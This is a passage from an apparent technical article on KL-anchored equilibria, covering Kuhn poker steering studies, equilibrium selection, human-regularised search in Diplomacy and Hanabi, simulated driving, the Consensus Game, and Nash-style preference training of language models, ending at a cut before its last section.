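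Leal's first study changed the reference and the policy's starting point together, so it couldn't show which one mattered. Another test varied them separately. A policy that started out bluffing 5% of the time with a reference at 30% ended at 30%, and one that started at 30% with a reference at 5% ended at 5%. With a fixed reference, a zero-sum game has only one anchored equilibrium, so training that converges must reach it from any starting point.

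Steering worked less well in three situations:

- **References that are not equilibria.** When Leal mixed an equilibrium with uniform play and kept the result as a fixed reference, the two players' exploitabilities added up to between 0.08 and 0.25. That is large for Kuhn poker, where the first player's expected loss is only 0.056. Lowering the anchor strength from 2 to 0.35 cut the figure from 0.25 to 0.085, but at 0.25 training became unstable and exploitability rose again.
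- **Targets near the edge of the set.** In the game with payoffs of 3 and −1, the first action's equilibrium probability can be at most 1/3. With resets, a target of 0.32 led to 0.186, which is an equilibrium but the wrong one. An exact algorithm would have stayed at the target, so the error must come from the training, perhaps from resetting the reference before the policy had settled.
- **Crudely biased references.** In the first study, Leal varied how strongly the reference in Kuhn poker favoured betting. The selected equilibrium moved in the predicted direction for moderate biases, but for extreme ones the bluff frequency fell when it should have risen. In the third, a reference tilted towards safe actions should have led to a bluff frequency of 0.029, and training ended at 0.115.

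Too large a training step can also spoil the selection while exploitability stays low. In matching pennies with the option to sit out, larger steps led to policies that were close to equilibrium, but different runs ended near different equilibria. A low exploitability score therefore can't show that the reference has selected the intended equilibrium.

One independent researcher did all three studies, on games with at most 12 decision situations. The few neural networks in the third study had fewer than 800 parameters. They followed the reference about as well as a plain table of probabilities did, although the ones with attention, the main component of language models, varied more between runs. These results don't show how closely a large network would follow its reference in a game the size of Stratego.

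### When the choice affects payoffs

All equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game earn exactly the game's value against an opponent who plays a best response. Leal's steered Kuhn policies confirm this, with worst-case payoffs that differ by about 0.0001 of a chip. The choice of equilibrium can affect the payoff when the opponent makes mistakes.

Kuhn poker is small enough to work this out by hand. Suppose the second player follows the equilibrium policy except for a single mistake. In one case it always calls a bet when holding a jack, which can't win. In the other, it always bets a queen after a pass. The first player's average winnings, in chips per hand, are then:

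| Bluff frequency α | No mistake | Calls with a jack | Bets a queen after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.056 | −0.056 | 0.111 |
| 0.18 | −0.056 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| 1/3 | −0.056 | 0.111 | −0.056 |

Calling with a jack costs the second player a chip whenever the first player bets a king, so the first player gains by betting often. Betting a queen costs the second player a chip whenever the first player has passed with a king, so the first player gains by passing. The policy near maximum entropy profits from both mistakes but is not the best policy against either. However often the second player bluffs with a jack or calls with a queen, every equilibrium policy still loses 1/18.

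In the first study, Leal tested the Kuhn policies against opponents who fold or call too often. The near-maximum-entropy policy matched or beat the CFR+ policy against all 25 variants, by up to 0.018 of a chip, and Leal describes it as the better hedge. But both mistakes reward betting, and CFR+ bluffed only 7% of the time. In the third study, the payoff against an opponent who folds too often rose steadily with bluff frequency, so a policy that bluffs more than the maximum-entropy one would do even better against that opponent.

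Leal also found differences of less than 0.01 in matrix games. In the game with payoffs of 3 and −1, exact equilibrium policies can't produce any difference, because each earns 1/3 against both of player 2's actions. The differences there must come from CFR+ not having fully converged.

The choice of equilibrium also affects benchmarks. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains poker agents to exploit weak play, tests them in Kuhn poker against the equilibrium with α = 1/3. An agent that wrongly calls with a jack loses more against this opponent than against any other equilibrium policy, but one that wrongly bets with a queen after a pass loses nothing by it.

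### Games that are not zero-sum

In general-sum games, the players' payoffs can differ between equilibria, so the choice of equilibrium matters even when nobody makes mistakes. The selection proof fails here because it relies on one player's gain being the other's loss.

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed selecting the Nash equilibrium at the end of the logit path that starts from uniform play. Economists call it the limiting logit equilibrium. Gambit, a game theory software package, computes the path with a method from Turocy (2005), *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*.

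Turocy concluded that in games with two players and two actions each, the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a coordination game, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) showed in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* that the path does not always lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

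A simple game shows how the two can come apart. Two players each choose A or B and get nothing unless they match. If both choose A, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, each gets 4. The products are 10 for A and 16 for B, so B is risk-dominant. Yet the logit path leads to A:

| Anchor strength τ | Player 1 chooses A | Player 2 chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 50% | 50% |
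| 5 | 62% | 45% |
| 2 | 85% | 53% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 73% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 100% |

Against a random opponent, player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B. Player 1 has more at stake, so at the same τ its choices respond more strongly to payoffs. Once player 1 mostly chooses A, player 2 does better by choosing A too. If both players prefer the same action against a random opponent, the path leads to that action.

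The result doesn't always depend on the logit formula. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) gives conditions on the payoffs of a coordination game under which every kind of noise that treats all players the same and all actions the same connects uniform play to the same Nash equilibrium. *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (Zhang, 2012) extends the path beyond logit to a wide class of response rules and shows that in symmetric games it ends at an equilibrium where all players use the same policy.

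With a non-uniform reference, the path starts at the reference but need not end at the nearest equilibrium. In the two-driver example, if both references choose left 60% of the time, the closest Nash equilibrium is the one where both drivers toss a coin. Its divergence is 0.02 nats per driver, compared with 0.51 for always choosing left. But as τ falls, each driver's tendency to choose left makes left more attractive to the other, and the path leads to both always choosing left.

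Unlike in a zero-sum game, a weak anchor can leave several anchored equilibria, so the starting policy can also affect which one training reaches. At τ = 0.25, for example, drivers who start training mostly on the right can end up choosing right about 96% of the time, even though both references favour left.

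## What does a human-imitating reference do in games of cooperation?

An exact equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in a game of cooperation. For example, driving on the left is part of an equilibrium, but it is a bad policy in a country where everyone else drives on the right.

People who play together use only a few of the conventions a game allows, and a program can't learn which ones from the payoffs alone. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example, because a program that learned to communicate only by playing with copies of itself would almost certainly not develop English. Records of human play contain these conventions, so developers train a policy to imitate the records and use that policy as the reference.

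### Two conventions

Take the road game again, but call the two sides conventions A and B, and let both players' references choose A with probability p. Matching on either convention pays 1. If x is the probability of A at the anchored equilibrium, then A pays x, B pays 1 − x, and the odds formula gives

log[x/(1 − x)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + (2x − 1)/τ

Both players must have the same x. If one chose A more often, that player would be facing the partner who chose it less, and so would have less reason to choose it. If matching on B pays 2, the last term becomes (3x − 2)/τ. The solutions for x at τ = 0.25 are:

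| Reference's probability of A | Both conventions pay 1 | B pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2%, 50%, 98% | under 1%, 77%, 98% |
| 70% | 7%, 27%, 99% | under 1%, 65%, 99% |
| 80% | over 99% | under 1%, 58%, over 99% |
| 99.5% | over 99% | over 99% |

When there are three solutions, the middle one is unstable because a small move by one player towards either convention makes that convention more attractive to the other player.

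We can find where the equilibrium at B disappears by rearranging the equation to give the reference's log-odds for each x. On B's side these log-odds peak at 1.07, or p = 74%, so a reference that favours A more strongly than that leaves only the equilibrium at A. When B's payoff is 2, the peak is 4.61, or 99%. A weaker anchor raises the thresholds, and at τ = 0.1 the 74% threshold rises to 99.8%.

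The anchor can therefore determine which convention the players use, whether or not that convention is good. With a reference at 99.5%, both players choose A and earn about 1 each, although they could earn 2 by switching together.

In practice, the reference can keep players at the worse convention even if it chooses A much less than 99% of the time. Training that starts at the reference moves towards whichever convention currently pays more. When B pays 2, training moves towards A if the reference chooses A more than two thirds of the time, even though the better equilibrium still exists.

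Whether this is a fault depends on whether the partner can switch too. Suppose a program joins people who choose A 70% of the time and won't change. Even if matching on B is worth 2 and matching on A is worth 1, always choosing A earns 0.7 on average and always choosing B earns 0.6. If both are worth 1, a program that learned B in self-play earns only 0.3. A perfect imitation of the people earns 0.58, because it copies their inconsistency. The anchored equilibrium near A earns almost 0.7, the most possible with these partners, because it keeps their convention but removes most of the inconsistency.

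### Searching close to human play

Jacob and colleagues built this idea into piKL-hedge, an algorithm that computes a policy for one turn of a game. On each iteration, every player samples an action, and the algorithm updates Q(a), the average payoff that action a would have earned against the others' actions so far. The next policy is

π(a) ∝ exp{[Q(a) + τ log μ(a)] / (κ + τ)}

where κ shrinks towards zero as the iterations accumulate. Once κ is negligible, this is the anchored formula, μ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ). The output is the average policy over all iterations, and its KL divergence from the reference is at most the largest possible reward divided by τ.

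With more than two players, the theory guarantees only that no player could have done noticeably better, in anchored payoffs, by using one fixed policy throughout. This is a weaker guarantee than an anchored equilibrium.

The researchers tested piKL-hedge in Diplomacy without negotiation, where players can communicate only through their moves. The seven players' scores add up to a constant, but any group of them can gain by working together against the rest. The program shortlisted likely actions, estimated their results with a network trained on human games, and ran piKL-hedge on the game restricted to those actions. The researchers measured strength by the program's score against six copies of the imitation policy, and human-likeness by how often its top choice matched the order a person gave.

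At τ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker anchor (τ = 0.001), it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human moves about 6% better. An anchor could not raise the score with one player and an accurate reward. It did here because it also made the program's expectations of the other players more accurate.

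Programs trained by self-play were far less human-like. DORA, a 2021 program that learned without human data, predicted 29% of human players' orders, and a related program that started from human data predicted 38%.

The result was different in chess and Go, which are not cooperative games. Standard tree search already acts roughly like an anchored optimiser when its starting policy comes from human games. With suitable settings, adding search made the models much stronger and also raised their accuracy at predicting human moves, from 53.2% to 54.3% for strong amateur chess players and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. Good players think ahead, so adding search to a model can make it resemble them more closely than imitation alone.

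### A distribution of anchor strengths

Using a single τ means modeling all players as equally careful. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues introduced DiL-piKL, a method that replaces the single τ with a probability distribution. On each iteration, every player draws a value of τ and uses the policy for that value. The different values can represent different types of player, some who follow habit and others who calculate.

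Letting τ vary between players makes large mistakes more plausible. For example, say the reference gives two actions equal probability, and half the players have τ = 0.1 while the other half have τ = 0.01. If one action is worse by 0.1, the players choose it about 13% of the time on average, the same rate as if they all had τ = 0.054. But if it is worse by 0.5, they choose it 0.33% of the time, compared with 0.009% for the single τ.

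The method also separates how a program expects others to play from how it plays itself. The program computes the equilibrium with every player drawing τ from the distribution, then chooses its own move with a small τ. During play, the distribution ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1. The program used 0.0001 for its own moves, except on the first turn, when it used 0.01, which gave more varied and human-like openings.

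Bakhtin and colleagues then used DiL-piKL in self-play training, with the imitation policy as a fixed reference. They trained two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus. Both modelled some players with τ = 0.1 and the rest with a smaller τ, which was 0.0001 in Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 in Diplodocus-High.

### The Diplomacy tournament

They entered both versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Two other programs took part. One was DORA, retrained with the same network design. The other, BRBot, had learned the best response to the imitation policy, with no anchor on its own play. Each program played 50 games. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the results included:

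| Participant | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% |

(An equal share would be 14.3%, and the margins are one standard error.)

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins are too wide to establish that Diplodocus beats the best people or to separate it clearly from BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much larger. DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so it probably did poorly here because it did not understand its partners. But BRBot also did well, and it used human data only to model the other players. The tournament is therefore better evidence for training with human-like partners than for anchoring the program's own policy.

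Diplodocus and BRBot differed more clearly in games between programs. Against a mixed pool, the Diplodocus versions scored 28% and 29%, and BRBot scored 18%, with standard errors of about 1%. But five of the eight programs in the pool used DiL-piKL themselves, which may have favoured Diplodocus.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three chose a Diplodocus version as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak. They criticised DORA for starting needless fights and BRBot for sending everyone signals of friendship, some of them nonsensical.

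Starting from human data was not enough to keep DNVI human-like. Its networks were first trained on human games, then by self-play without an anchor. Its accuracy at predicting human moves fell as self-play went on, and it scored 15% in the pool, little better than DORA's 13%. A variant that kept the updated policy out of the self-play games, to limit the drift from human play, scored 20%.

In the two-convention game, starting self-play from the human convention would have been enough to preserve it without an anchor, because each convention is stable once both players use it. An imitation policy in Diplomacy is not an equilibrium, so self-play changes it from the start. Without an anchor, nothing pulls the policy back toward human play when those changes work only with copies of itself.

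### A language model as the Diplomacy player

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used anchored search to produce training data for a language model, with DipNet, an older imitation program, as the reference. They ran piKL-hedge on positions from DipNet's games and trained the model towards a policy proportional to μ(a)^β exp(Q(a)), where β sets the weight of the reference μ. Since a player may command up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, the model chooses orders one unit at a time, each conditional on the orders already given. *DipLLM* proves that the product of the probabilities of these choices equals the intended policy over whole turns.

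In a pool of programs playing without search, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy program, averaged 20.8%. DipLLM used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. DipNet averaged only 1.8%, so a weak reference did not prevent a much stronger policy. But Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM only against other programs, and Cicero also relied on a version of piKL. Their results show that the method produces strong play, but not how well the model would cooperate with people.

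### Hanabi with human partners

Hanabi is a better test of cooperation because all players share one score. They see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints about what to play. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets zero. Programs trained together can average 24.6, often by using private codes that a new partner cannot understand.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used a human reference in three steps. They first ran search anchored to the reference at several strengths to model players of different skill. Next they trained a partner for those models that picks the action with the highest Q(a) + τ log μ(a). With τ = 0.1, as they set it, an action that people choose a tenth as often as another must be worth 0.23 points more to be picked over it. Finally, during play,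 they ran a search anchored to the trained partner to catch blunders in unfamiliar positions.

In the first experiment, 56 people of varied skill each played one game with each of three partners. They averaged 17.2 points with the anchored program, 16.7 with an unanchored best response to the imitation policy, and 14.5 with a human expert. The difference between the two programs was well within the error margins. In a second experiment, experts played over 110 games with each program and averaged 22.2 points with the anchored one and 21.2 with the unanchored one (p = 0.097). They got perfect scores in 32% of games with the anchored program and 23% with the unanchored one (p = 0.058). As in Diplomacy, a program that uses human data works well with people, but the evidence that it also needs an anchor on its own policy is only suggestive.

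The first experiment also shows that it matters whose play the reference imitates. The 14 experts among the testers averaged 23.1 with expert partners and 19.3 with the anchored program. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, while the training games came from a website that few experts use.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used anchored Hanabi policies as test partners for other programs. They trained imitation policies on about 148,000 games from a community that follows one family of conventions, then improved them through anchored self-play. These partners make tests easy to run and repeat. But a program that scores well with them is compatible with a model of that community, and it may work less well with people who play differently.

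### Driving, and studies with live partners

In the largest recent test, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated drivers for the equivalent of about 60 years. The drivers received a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reference learned to imitate human driving from as little as ten minutes of data.

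Their penalty is KL(μ‖π), which reverses the usual order of the two policies. For fixed payoffs, the best policy is then π(a) = τμ(a)/(c − q(a)), where c makes the probabilities sum to one. Worse actions lose probability much more gradually than under the exponential formula, and the penalty no longer forbids actions missing from the reference.

Each driver was tested among cars that replayed recorded human trips. Without an anchor, drivers caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. An anchor based on 30 minutes of data reduced this to 0.7%. The best imitation model, trained on 52 days of data, caused collisions in 1.6%. Anchored drivers also took longer, averaging 64 steps per trip compared with 38 for unanchored drivers, which tended to rush and cut through gaps.

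The anchor also had drawbacks. Drivers with the 30-minute reference left the road in 1.4% of replay scenarios, up from 0.6% without an anchor. With only ten minutes of data, total collisions rose to 3.9% from 2.7%, even though the driver was at fault in fewer of them. Cornelisse and colleagues note that it is unclear how the quality of the reference affects the result. Replayed cars cannot react, so the test measures whether a driver fits in with human traffic but not whether people can adapt to the driver.

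Two other 2026 studies used live partners, but neither tested a KL-anchored program. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 62 people herded virtual cattle with artificial teammates that moved the same way and differed only in which animal they chose to chase. Teams whose artificial teammate had learned by self-play differed most from pairs of people. Teams were closer to human pairs when the teammate had trained alongside a simple rule drawn from human behaviour, and closest when the teammate followed the rule itself. This supports the concern about self-play, though the remedy was to train with a human-like partner, much as with BRBot.

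Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, used explicit principles instead of imitation. They compared successes and failures in 3,456 encounters between a pedestrian and a car, each controlled by a person, and derived three principles: make the outcome predictable early, have one side yield when the other claims priority, and respect whichever side has the advantage. When paired with people, a model that followed these principles scored nearly four times as much as a baseline did, and 43% more than pairs of people. An anchor to average human play would have penalised some of that improvement. But someone had to identify the principles first, whereas an imitation policy can pick up conventions that nobody has written down.

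### Agreeing on what words mean

A language model may also give one answer to a question and then reject that answer when asked whether it is correct. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a cooperative signalling game between two parts of the model, a generator and a discriminator. A coin flip determines whether the generator is instructed to pick a correct or an incorrect answer from a list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both receive a payoff of 1 if the guess is right.

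The payoff rewards agreement, whether or not the answers are true. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could use "Nairobi" to signal correct and "Honolulu" to signal incorrect. If the discriminator reads the signals the same way, both players win every time, and this is a Nash equilibrium. To avoid this equilibrium, Jacob and colleagues anchor both players to the language model's original judgements and run piKL from there, without training the model further.

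With two possible answers, this is the two-convention game again. Suppose each player's reference favours the truthful code with probability r. At their setting of τ = 0.1, the equations are those of the equal-payoff game at τ = 0.2, because each instruction comes up only half the time. The false code remains an equilibrium until r exceeds 86%, but a search that starts at the references reaches the truthful code whenever r is above 50%. The game turns a slight preference in the references into near-certainty. At r = 60%, the players end up using the truthful code 99.5% of the time, and at r = 40% they use the false code just as consistently.

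The benchmarks used LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. On a set of hard science questions, the game raised the 7-billion model's accuracy from 47% to 59%, above the 56% of a LLaMA model nine times its size. Most of that gain came from the reference. Jacob and colleagues built it by comparing how likely each answer was when they asked the model for a correct answer and when they asked for an incorrect one. Ranking answers by this comparison alone gave 56.5%, and the game added about two points. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the 13-billion model scored 61% with the game and 69% with its discriminator alone. Weakening the generator's anchor and strengthening the discriminator's raised the game's score to 71%, so it helped to keep the discriminator, which was more accurate, closer to its reference.

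## What happens when language models are trained in anchored preference games?

Researchers have trained language models in the preference game as an alternative to RLHF, anchoring each model to its original version. This game rewards responses that people prefer, whereas the consensus game rewards agreement whether or not the answer is good.

### Why one score per response is not enough

In Munos and colleagues' three-person cycle, two people prefer response A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can match their preferences.

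A reward model fitted to these comparisons still gives each response a score, but the scores depend on how often each response appears in the training data. Munos and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly. If the data contain A, B and C equally often, all three get the same score, and RLHF leaves the model at its reference. If the data come from a reference that gives A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the best fit puts C 0.48 above A and B 0.48 below it. Those scores imply that 72% of people prefer C to B, but two thirds actually prefer B to C. With a weak anchor, RLHF would then teach the model to answer C almost every time. A preference model avoids this problem because it takes both responses as input and can therefore represent the cycle.

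The two approaches can also disagree when there is no cycle, because of the anchor. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 2.2 and 0.69. Without an anchor, both approaches choose the response with 2.2. Now suppose the model has to give the worst response twice as often as the best. Using only those two responses gives the highest average score, 0.73. Always giving the middle response averages 0.69, but it wins 50.5% of comparisons against that mixture. Munos and colleagues point out that a strong KL penalty can impose nearly this kind of constraint.

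They also argue that the Nash policy is more stable. In another example, people fall into three almost equal groups. RLHF without a penalty always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes makes it switch entirely to another, while the Nash policy continues to give each response close to a third of the time. An anchor removes much of this contrast. With a uniform reference, τ = 0.1 and one group a percentage point smaller than a third, RLHF gives the three responses 37%, 33% and 30% of the time.

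### How Nash-MD works

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues designed for the anchored game, repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current policy π_t with the reference μ. The blend gives response y a probability proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
2. For each response, find the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply the blend's probability of each response by exp(η × that preference), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

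The blend is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities, so a response is likely under the blend only if neither policy makes it very unlikely. The update uses the blend as both the opponent and the starting point. Ordinary mirror descent starts from the same blend but uses the current policy as the opponent.

The convergence proof uses a step size that shrinks as η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), where t counts the steps so far. The reference's weight in the blend, ητ, is 2/(t + 2) for every τ, so the opponent is the reference itself at first and almost entirely the current policy after about 100 steps. After T steps, the KL divergence of the anchored equilibrium from the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.008, this bound takes about 125,000 steps to fall to 1 nat.

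A language model has too many possible responses to compute these updates exactly. The practical version takes gradient steps instead, and it blends the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which is not quite the same as blending whole responses. The reference has a constant weight β in the blend, chosen separately from τ. The anchor strength τ still sets the penalty for moving away from the reference, while β determines the opponent, which is the policy itself at β = 0 and the reference at β = 1.

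A constant β also changes where training ends. The policy stops changing when it is the best anchored reply to the blend, rather than to itself. With a weak anchor, this makes the blend close to a Nash policy, so the policy itself has to lean away from the reference. In the cycle, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. If the reference gives A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, then as τ falls to zero with β = 0.125, the policy approaches 27% for A and about 36% for each of the others. At β = 0.5, A gets only 6%, and at β = 1, the policy always answers C. Munos and colleagues suggest lowering β towards zero during training, which would remove this error.

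### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the practical version on summaries of Reddit posts, using models that are small by current standards. The payoffs came from a preference model with 3 billion parameters, which was trained on about 93,000 human comparisons and matched human judgments on roughly 78% of test pairs. All the policies below started from the same reference and trained for 10,000 steps, and those in the preference game used τ = 0.008. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pairing of policies, with an error margin of at most 2.3 points.

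| Weight of the reference in the opponent (β) | Preferred to the reference | Preferred to self-play | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | – | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference only) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% |

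The decline above β = 0.5 is clear. The advantage of β = 0.125 is less certain, because the win rate against self-play drops by nine points at 0.25 and then partly recovers. Differences between training runs could produce swings of that size, and the error margin covers only the sampling of summaries.

The policy trained only against the reference probably stopped well short of its optimum. It scored 93% against the reference on the anchored payoff, the lowest of all the trained policies, although its training was meant to maximise this score. Once a policy beats a weak opponent almost every time, most of its responses earn nearly the same payoff, so it has little left to learn from. Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy may instead have exploited the preference model by overfitting to that one opponent, but their anchored payoff figures make this doubtful.

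They present the experiment as a demonstration of the method and do not claim that it beats RLHF. The RLHF policy learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model, so the comparison also depends on which of those two models was better. They used the same training settings for every version of the game without trying to optimise them. They also used PaLM 2 as the judge, although human judges would have been ideal.

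### INPO, and removing the anchor

Estimating how often each response beats the current policy takes many comparisons. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces INPO, which avoids this estimation and needs only the winner of each comparison. Its target is the Nash-MD update with the current policy as the opponent. For each pair of responses, training pushes the log-odds of the winner over the loser to exceed the blend's log-odds by η/2. If one response beats another 70% of the time, the target for its log-odds over the other is η/2 above the blend's in 70% of comparisons and η/2 below in 30%, which averages to 0.2η above. Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact solution is the intended update, provided both responses are random draws from the current policy.

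In their experiments, they instead drew eight responses per prompt, ran a knockout tournament among the responses and trained on the best and the worst. The proof therefore doesn't cover the method as they used it.

Three rounds of INPO training raised the score of a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters from 16.0% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own, and the score is adjusted for length. SPPO, a self-play method without an anchor, reached 32.8%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, INPO scored 37.8% and SPPO scored 29.2%.

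Little of that lead comes from the anchor. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with τ set to zero:

| Source of the preferences | Anchor | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | yes | 42.6% | 37.8% |
| Preference model | no | 41.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model | yes | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Reward model | no | 35.4% | 33.6% |

The anchored policy does better in all four comparisons, and in two more on a third benchmark, but the differences are about the size of the sampling error on so few questions. Replacing the reward model with a preference model made a bigger difference. The anchor may also have a larger effect over longer training than this test shows. Even with τ at zero, each round penalises the policy for moving away from the previous round's policy, and three rounds may not be enough for it to drift far from the original.

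Zhang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving general abilities. INPO raised the average on six academic benchmarks from 55.5 to 60.0. But SPPO reached 59.5 without an anchor, so these benchmarks show no loss of ability that an anchor could have prevented.

### Changing the type of penalty

In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found larger effects. They added different penalties to SPPO and trained several models for three rounds. The payoffs came from PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters.

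KL(π‖μ), the usual penalty, is often called reverse KL, and KL(μ‖π) is called forward KL. The chi-squared penalty averages the squared difference between π(y)/μ(y) and 1 over responses from the reference. As a response's payoff rises, π(y)/μ(y) grows exponentially under reverse KL but only linearly under chi-squared. At τ = 0.1, a response in a preference game can therefore become at most 11 times as likely as under the reference with chi-squared, compared with about 22,000 times with reverse KL. Forward KL, used in the driving experiments, heavily penalizes a policy for abandoning anything the reference does.

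The results after three rounds were as follows, with win rates from AlpacaEval 2.0. Overlap is the self-BLEU score, which measures how much wording is shared among 16 answers to the same prompt, so a lower score means more variety. Length is in characters.

| Penalty | Mistral-7B: win rate | Mistral-7B: overlap | LLaMA-3-8B: win rate | LLaMA-3-8B: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.758 | 38.8% | 2,066 |
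| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 | 43.7% | 2,504 |
| Forward KL | – | – | 36.6% | 1,948 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 | 41.8% | 2,465 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 | – | – |

Reverse KL raised the win rate on both models. It also raised it on a third, Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, but only from 50.5% to 51.8%. Forward KL shortened the answers and lowered the win rate. Combining the two worked best on Mistral, where forward KL offset some of the extra length. Without a penalty, the win rate in a nine-round run on Mistral peaked at 29.2% in the third round and fell to 24.5% by the ninth, as the average answer grew from 2,051 characters to 3,402.

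The gain in variety fits the theory. An anchored policy keeps the reference's odds between equally good responses, while nothing in self-play without an anchor keeps all of them in use. Tang and colleagues show this in a toy problem with a curve of equally good actions, where the unanchored policy collapsed to a single point and the anchored one stayed spread out.

Strengthening the reverse KL penalty also lengthened the trained model's answers, which is harder to explain. The original Mistral model's answers averaged 1,676 characters, so a stronger pull towards it should have shortened them. The better win rates therefore can't come simply from staying closer to the reference. Three rounds are probably too few to reach an equilibrium, and the penalty may have helped mainly by changing the path training took.

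Another weakness of the forward KL result is that, in the version shown here, Tang and colleagues estimated the penalty from the trained policy's own responses and capped the gradients. Forward KL is mainly meant to penalize the policy for dropping responses, but responses it has become very unlikely to produce rarely appear in such a sample. The paper's convergence proof also doesn't cover forward KL on its own, though it covers the other penalties and the combination.

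They tuned the strength of each penalty. With the reverse KL coefficient fixed at 0.5, cutting the forward KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered Mistral's win rate from 35.4% to 32.2%. The method multiplies preferences by a step size before subtracting the penalty, so the equivalent τ is proportional to the coefficient divided by that step size. A coefficient of 0.5 can therefore be a weak anchor if the step size is large.

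### Risk and errors in the preference model

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine the effect of τ when average preferences are misleading or inaccurate. Horwitz and colleagues change the payoff so that players care about their bad outcomes as well as their average. Suppose the opponent answers B or C with equal probability. One response beats each of them 60% of the time, while another always beats B but beats C only 20% of the time. Both responses win 60% of the time overall, so the ordinary anchored policy keeps the reference's odds between them. A player who cares only about the worse half of its matchups values the two responses at 0.6 and 0.2. At τ = 0.1, that difference multiplies the reference's odds in favour of the steadier response by about 55.

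The ordinary game has one equilibrium for every τ above zero. For the risk-sensitive game, Horwitz and colleagues guarantee convergence to a single equilibrium only if the anchor is stronger, with τ more than twice a measure of how much the risk adjustment distorts the payoffs. In their experiments, the risk-adjusted policies did about as well as ordinary ones on preference and better on safety.

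Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, bound how much an opponent can gain against a policy that is at equilibrium in a game with estimated preferences. In the simplest version of their model, with a KL penalty of strength τ and a typical estimation error of e, the gain is at most (1 + 2/τ)e² or roughly e, whichever is smaller. The squared bound is smaller for errors below about 5 percentage points at τ = 0.1, but only for errors below 0.4 points at τ = 0.008, so a stronger anchor makes small errors less harmful. Similar bounds hold for every strongly convex penalty. These bounds apply to the gain in the anchored payoff, so they don't limit exploitability in the original game.

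### Win rates and distance from Nash

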